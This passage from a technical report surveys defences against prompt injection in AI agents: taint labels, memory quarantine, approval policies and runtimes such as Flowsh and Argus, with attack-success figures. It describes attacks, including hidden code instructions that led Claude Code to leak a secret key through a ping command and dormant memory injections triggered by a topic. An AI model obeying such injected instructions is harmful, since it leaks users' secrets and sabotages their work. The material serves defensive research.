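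Restoring a backup can also undo a clean-up. It shouldn't bring back a permission that an administrator has withdrawn since the backup was made. Agent libOS prevents this by restoring only permissions that are still in force. Similarly, a program that restores an agent's memory needs to reapply every quarantine and deletion made since the backup before the agent reads anything.

### Effects that no clean-up can reverse

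Some of what a tainted session did lies outside the operator's control.

| Effect | Possible remedy | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Changed file | Restore an earlier version | Work that others based on the changed file |
| Scheduled task | Cancel it | Anything it did in earlier runs |
| Payment | Ask the bank to return it | The loss, if the bank can't recover the money |
| Leaked password | Change it | Whatever the attacker did in the meantime |
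| Message to another agent | Warn its operator and trace what it wrote | Copies in systems that keep no records |
| Email containing private data | Tell the people affected | The recipient's knowledge of the data |

An email program may be able to delete an unread message from some inboxes, but it can't undo the disclosure once a recipient has read the message. Zhang likewise says that Agent libOS can't reverse such effects or stop a trusted recipient from forwarding data. A record of the agent's actions still helps, because the operator can use it to work out whom to warn and which passwords to change.

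### When everything becomes untrusted

If stored taint never expires, it spreads through an agent's memory, which is a long-term form of label creep. Suppose 10% of an agent's memories are untrusted and each session loads ten at random. The chance that a session loads at least one untrusted memory is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and everything such a session saves is also untrusted. Once the untrusted share reaches 30%, about 97% of sessions start tainted. Real systems don't choose memories at random, but the untrusted share still grows.

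Merging memories makes the problem worse. In Motwani's tests with labels but no enforcement, the program combined the user's own statements with outside notes on the same topic, which made the result untrusted. Careful models then asked the user for the same information again. Of Claude Sonnet 5.5's 130 exchanges with the user, 55 were about a detail the user had already supplied. Keeping trusted and untrusted memories separate stopped this.

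With that separation and full enforcement, the agents completed 86% of requests correctly without involving the user when there was no attack. Nearly all the rest needed the user because they relied on 15 legitimate facts that had arrived in outside documents. Each fact required one exchange with the user at first use, after which the runtime stored the value as the user's own. The number of exchanges therefore depends on how many outside facts the agent relies on, not on how often it reuses them. However, the simulated user always knew the right answer, while a real user might copy an account number from the same hostile email the agent had read.

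### Is age a reason to trust?

"Expiry" can mean deleting an old untrusted item or removing its untrusted label. Deletion is safe for integrity, but it loses information. Motwani's runtime deleted untrusted memories after 20 sessions. With this defence, three models lacked a detail they needed in 1–4% of requests, up from none without it. RTW-A also limits how long promoted memories last, so trust expires in that design.

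Removing the label because an item is old is much harder to justify. Let p be the probability that an item is hostile, and q the probability that a hostile item would have done nothing visible so far. If harmless items never cause trouble, then after a quiet period the probability that the item is hostile is

pq / (pq + 1 − p)

If p is 1% and q is 50%, this falls to about 0.5%. But if an instruction takes effect only when the user mentions tax, q stays close to 1 until then, so the probability stays at about 1% however many sessions pass before that. The attack by Das and colleagues, which survived 100 ordinary sessions, is of this kind.

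Attacks often weaken with time. In the longer runs by Yang and colleagues, four of the five memory systems produced fewer harmful actions as more sessions passed, mostly because they retrieved the hostile content less often. The fifth, Letta, kept producing them in about 15% of tasks, even after more than 30 sessions. Less frequent retrieval makes an attack less likely, but the content is just as dangerous when the agent does retrieve it.

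A periodic review could justify changing a label if the reviewer has new evidence, such as confirmation from the supplier through a known phone number. Asking a person about a fact when the agent first needs it probably uses their time better than having them review the whole memory on a schedule, since many stored facts may never matter. Scheduled reviews make more sense for trusted facts that can go out of date. The supplier's payment details, even if they had been genuine, would have been wrong after June 30.

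## What do current products and runtimes do?

Products that track taint mostly leave it in place and ask a person to approve each call that the taint blocks. Microsoft's experimental labels can work this way, and Flowsh, a research runtime, also does. GitHub's automated workflows instead remove untrusted text before the model reads it, unless a maintainer has approved the text. The common approval policies for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, depend on the action the agent proposes, not on what it has read.

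### Microsoft's labels in GitHub Copilot CLI

GitHub Copilot CLI is a coding agent that runs in a terminal. Microsoft and GitHub have added an experimental setting that gives each session a context label and attaches it to every tool call.

The labels come from the GitHub MCP server, which gives agents access to GitHub through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. The server labels files and issues from public repositories as untrusted and public, and those from private repositories as trusted and private. As in the earlier bug-report example, an agent that has read both an outsider's public issue and private data is not allowed to post publicly. An agent that works only in public repositories, or only in private ones, can finish without interruption.

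These labels are coarse. An issue that a maintainer writes in a public repository counts as untrusted, and a stranger's text counts as trusted if an employee pastes it into a private repository.

Microsoft has published the full policy for one tool, which posts messages to a channel in its chat program, Teams. If the context is trusted, the agent may post. If it is untrusted, the policy engine looks up the channel's members and works out who lacks permission to read the message:

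missing = channel members − permitted readers

If this set is empty, the agent may post. Otherwise the program asks the user and lists the people who would gain access. For a message that only Alex and Priya may read, the results are:

| Context | Channel members | Result |
|---|---|---|
| trusted | Alex, Priya, Marco | the agent posts |
| untrusted | Alex, Priya | the agent posts |
| untrusted | Alex, Priya, Marco | the program asks the user, listing Marco |

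The policy ends with a refusal, but the program seems never to reach it, because the condition for asking the user is that at least zero people lack permission, which is always true.

In the first row, Marco receives private information without the user being asked, because a trusted context is enough to allow this. In the earlier example of the unanswered emails, the same policy would let the agent send Marco the sales figures if both emails counted as trusted. In the second row, an attacker could still get the agent to post a phishing link to colleagues who are allowed to read the message.

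Copilot CLI enforces policies only for selected tools on the GitHub server, and not yet for other MCP servers. Microsoft has released a gateway that can add labels to other servers, but a developer has to describe each tool's output, write code to label the results, and choose or write a policy. A quicker option is to use the annotations that some tools already have. For example, a tool marked as destructive could always require approval, though this is only as reliable as the annotations.

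### Hiding and approval in the Agent Framework

Microsoft announced labels for the Agent Framework, the toolkit from the earlier bug-report example, in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (May 2026). The labels work only in Python.

By default, the framework hides untrusted results from the planner, as FIDES does. If a call breaks a policy, the framework normally returns an error. Microsoft also offers an option to request the user's approval instead, with a prompt that names the tool and the label responsible. An approval covers only that call. With this option on, if an agent tries to post the project's passwords, the user decides whether the call goes through.

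Microsoft is considering letting labels weaken when a program summarises a long conversation, which would be a form of downgrading.

Developers can also run the framework with labels on and enforcement off, then check the log for calls that enforcement would have blocked. Such logs could provide the missing figures on how often taint interrupts real sessions.

### GitHub's filter

GitHub Agentic Workflows run agents automatically in a repository, for example to sort new issues. GitHub gives each item one of five integrity levels:

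| Level | Items at this level |
|---|---|
| merged | merged pull requests and commits on the main branch |
| approved | items from owners, members and collaborators; everything in private repositories |
| unapproved | items from contributors and first-time contributors |
| none | items from people with no history of contributing |
| blocked | items from accounts the operator has blocked |

The operator sets a minimum level, and a gateway removes everything below it before the model sees the results. The default minimum for public repositories is "approved", while private repositories have no automatic filter. As in Biba's strict integrity policy, the agent keeps its privileges but doesn't get the removed data.

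A maintainer can endorse an item by adding an approval label or, if the operator enables reactions, a thumbs-up or a heart. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains that a thumbs-down from a qualified maintainer overrides these approvals, and that nothing can promote an item from a blocked account. The maintainer decides outside the session and before the agent reads the item, so a tainted session does not endorse its own input.

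Approval labels have two possible weaknesses. The gateway checks that a person who reacts is trusted enough, but the published rule for labels requires only that the label be present. An agent that labels issues should therefore not be able to apply an approval label, because instructions in a hostile issue could lead it to apply one. The rules also don't mention edits, so if an author can change an issue after a maintainer approves it, the new text may keep the approval.

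GitHub Next reports that the system tracks secrecy labels but does not yet enforce them, so the filter cannot prevent secrets from leaking between repositories. The filter also lets through anything written from a maintainer's hijacked account. Other layers have to limit the damage in these cases. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) lists one such layer, staging and vetting all writes, among the design's four principles.

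### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives developers a rule for designing agents. Within a session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three and the agent can't start a new session, the agent needs supervision through human approval or another reliable check. Meta describes a new session as one with a fresh context window. As with any reset, the developer would also have to control which saved notes and files the new session can read.

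An agent may also change which properties it has during a session. For example, it can browse the web with A and C, then permanently lose the ability to communicate when it gains access to internal systems. This exchanges one privilege for another and leaves the taint in place.

Unlike a sticky integrity check, the rule lets an agent with A and C fill in web forms after reading hostile pages, because the agent has no access to private data or sensitive systems. Meta's example is a research assistant whose browser runs in a sandbox without the user's existing logins.

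### Fixed permissions in coding agents

OpenAI describes two layers of control in Codex. The sandbox limits what commands can do, including where they can write and whether they can use the network. The approval policy determines when Codex has to ask the user.

OpenAI lists three common approval policies. Under the first, called `untrusted` after the commands it restricts, the agent asks for approval before running any command outside a trusted set. Under the second, it asks when it needs to go beyond the sandbox, and under the third, it never asks. None of these policies depends on what the agent has read, so under them a hostile web page doesn't reduce the agent's permissions, and there are none to restore.

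If the user chooses to have a second model review approval requests, what the agent has read can affect whether a request is approved. OpenAI intends this reviewer to block actions that follow instructions from untrusted content against the user's wishes. However, OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that actions the sandbox and policy already allow go ahead without review.

OpenAI's advice to companies is closer to the integrity check. *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends preventing untrusted context from authorising consequential actions by itself. In its example, a file in a repository tells a coding agent to install an unapproved package and disable a security test. Repository policies should block both changes, and the agent's permissions should let it propose a fix but not merge one.

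Kim and colleagues write that Anthropic's Claude Code, like Codex, relies mainly on approvals and fixed sandboxes. Fixed rules can allow a harmful use of an ordinary command. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack in which instructions hidden in a code file led Claude Code to read a secret key and put it in the address for `ping`, a command that tests network connections. Claude Code asked for approval before many commands that could send data, but not before `ping`. Looking up the address sent the key to the attacker.

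### Flowsh: labels on commands and files

Labelling shell commands is difficult because one command can start other programs and open many files. Flowsh, the system Kim and colleagues built, runs each command in a sandbox and records what it opens. Leaving aside any hidden variables in the command, its label is

command label = context label ⊔ labels of files opened ⊔ labels of servers contacted

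Flowsh holds a command's file changes in a separate layer and checks them after the command finishes. It checks network requests before sending them, since it can't undo them. The command's output and any files it changes receive the command's label. Flowsh stores these labels with the files, so they survive a new session or a restart.

Under the policy Kim and colleagues tested, a command that has read untrusted data may still change ordinary files in the task's folder and send public data anywhere. It may send private data only to servers allowed to read it. Anything else needs the user's approval, which covers one command and leaves the labels unchanged. An attacker could still corrupt ordinary source code in the project. The file's label would restrict later agent commands that read it, but it wouldn't stop the user from running the code outside Flowsh.

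Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh with GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office and research tasks and on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks. They compared it with a sandbox that allowed everything. When approvals were available, Flowsh requested approval for every call it could not guarantee to be safe, and an ideal approver refused only calls that an attack had influenced.

| Measure | Permissive sandbox | Flowsh |
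|---|---|---|
| Office and research tasks completed, with approvals | 96.1% | 88.2% |
| Approvals per completed task | 6.7 | 1.2 |
| Office and research tasks completed, without approvals | 94.1% | 58.8% |
| Successful attacks, without approvals | 51 of 51 | 0 of 40 |
| Terminal-Bench tasks completed, with approvals | 77.5% | 67.8% |
| Approvals per completed Terminal-Bench task | 9.7 | 0.4 |
| Terminal-Bench tasks completed, without approvals | 77.9% | 61.8% |

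A third option, a fixed sandbox based on Claude Code's profiles, completed 76.5% of the office and research tasks without approvals, compared with 58.8% for Flowsh. However, 3 of 39 attacks on the sandbox succeeded.

Without approvals, Flowsh completed all 18 runs that used only trusted data and all 6 that combined untrusted data with public data, but only 6 of the 27 that combined untrusted data with private data. With approvals, it completed 21 of those 27, using about 2.5 approvals per completed task. Almost all the failures in these tasks therefore came from combining untrusted data with private data, not from untrusted data alone.

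In 39 of 45 attack runs with an approver, Flowsh's first question was about the attack itself. Kim and colleagues have not tested how well people would answer these questions. Completed tasks took 17–34% longer with Flowsh, and it can't support programs that keep running after a command ends.

### Argus: taint in the operating system

Argus works in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so developers can add it without changing the agent. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) calls a process tainted when it has read a sensitive file, such as a stored password. Reading a web page does not taint a process, although it would in the usual sense of the term in agent security.

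Argus takes permissions only from the user's typed instructions and the administrator's settings, never from web pages. A model lists the files and servers that the user names, and fixed code discards any that do not appear in the user's own words. The agent may also work in its own folder and contact pre-approved servers, such as a package library. If the agent tries to send data elsewhere or change other files, the kernel pauses the operation while an auditor model judges whether the operation fits the user's request. If the auditor refuses, Argus stops that command and lets the agent try another approach.

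After the agent reads a sensitive file, it may send data freely only to servers the user named. The auditor must judge any other destination, even a pre-approved one, and each approval covers one operation. The taint from reading the file spreads to every later command and lasts for the session, and Kashyap and colleagues describe no way to lift it. The user can still permit another server by naming it in a new instruction, but this doesn't remove the taint.

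Kashyap and colleagues tested Argus on 126 attack scenarios, running each five times and counting an attack as successful if any run succeeded.

| Model | Attacks succeeding without Argus | Attacks succeeding with Argus |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 38.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% |

On average, 74.1% of attacks failed with Argus on, but this includes attacks that the models refused on their own. Argus reduced the attack success rate by an average of 28.6 percentage points and task completion by only 0.7 points. In the six scenarios that directly tested its authorisation rules, Argus helped only Claude Opus 4.7, and half the attacks still succeeded against each of the other three models.

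Flowsh and Argus used different benchmarks, so their attack rates aren't directly comparable. Flowsh blocks anything it can't justify from its labels, while Argus leaves uncertain cases to a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, which reads file names and commands that an attacker may have written.

### What each system restricts and who can permit more

| System | What triggers the restriction | What it blocks | Who can permit more | How long the permission lasts |
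|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot CLI labels | untrusted or private tool results | calls that fail the policy for selected GitHub tools | the user | one call |
| Agent Framework | untrusted or private content in the context | tools that don't accept that label | the user, if the developer enables approvals | one call |
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | an item below the minimum integrity level | the agent's access to that item | a maintainer, by label or reaction | while the label or reaction remains |
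| Rule of Two | all three properties in one session | running without supervision | a person or another reliable check | not specified |
| Codex, asking on request | an action that goes beyond the sandbox | that action, until review | the user or a reviewer model | at least that action |
| Flowsh | untrusted or private data in the context, files or network replies | changes to protected files; sending private data to servers not allowed to read it | the user | one command |
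| Argus | reading a sensitive file | sending data to servers the user didn't name | the auditor model | one operation |
| | | | the user, by naming a server in a new instruction | rest of the session |
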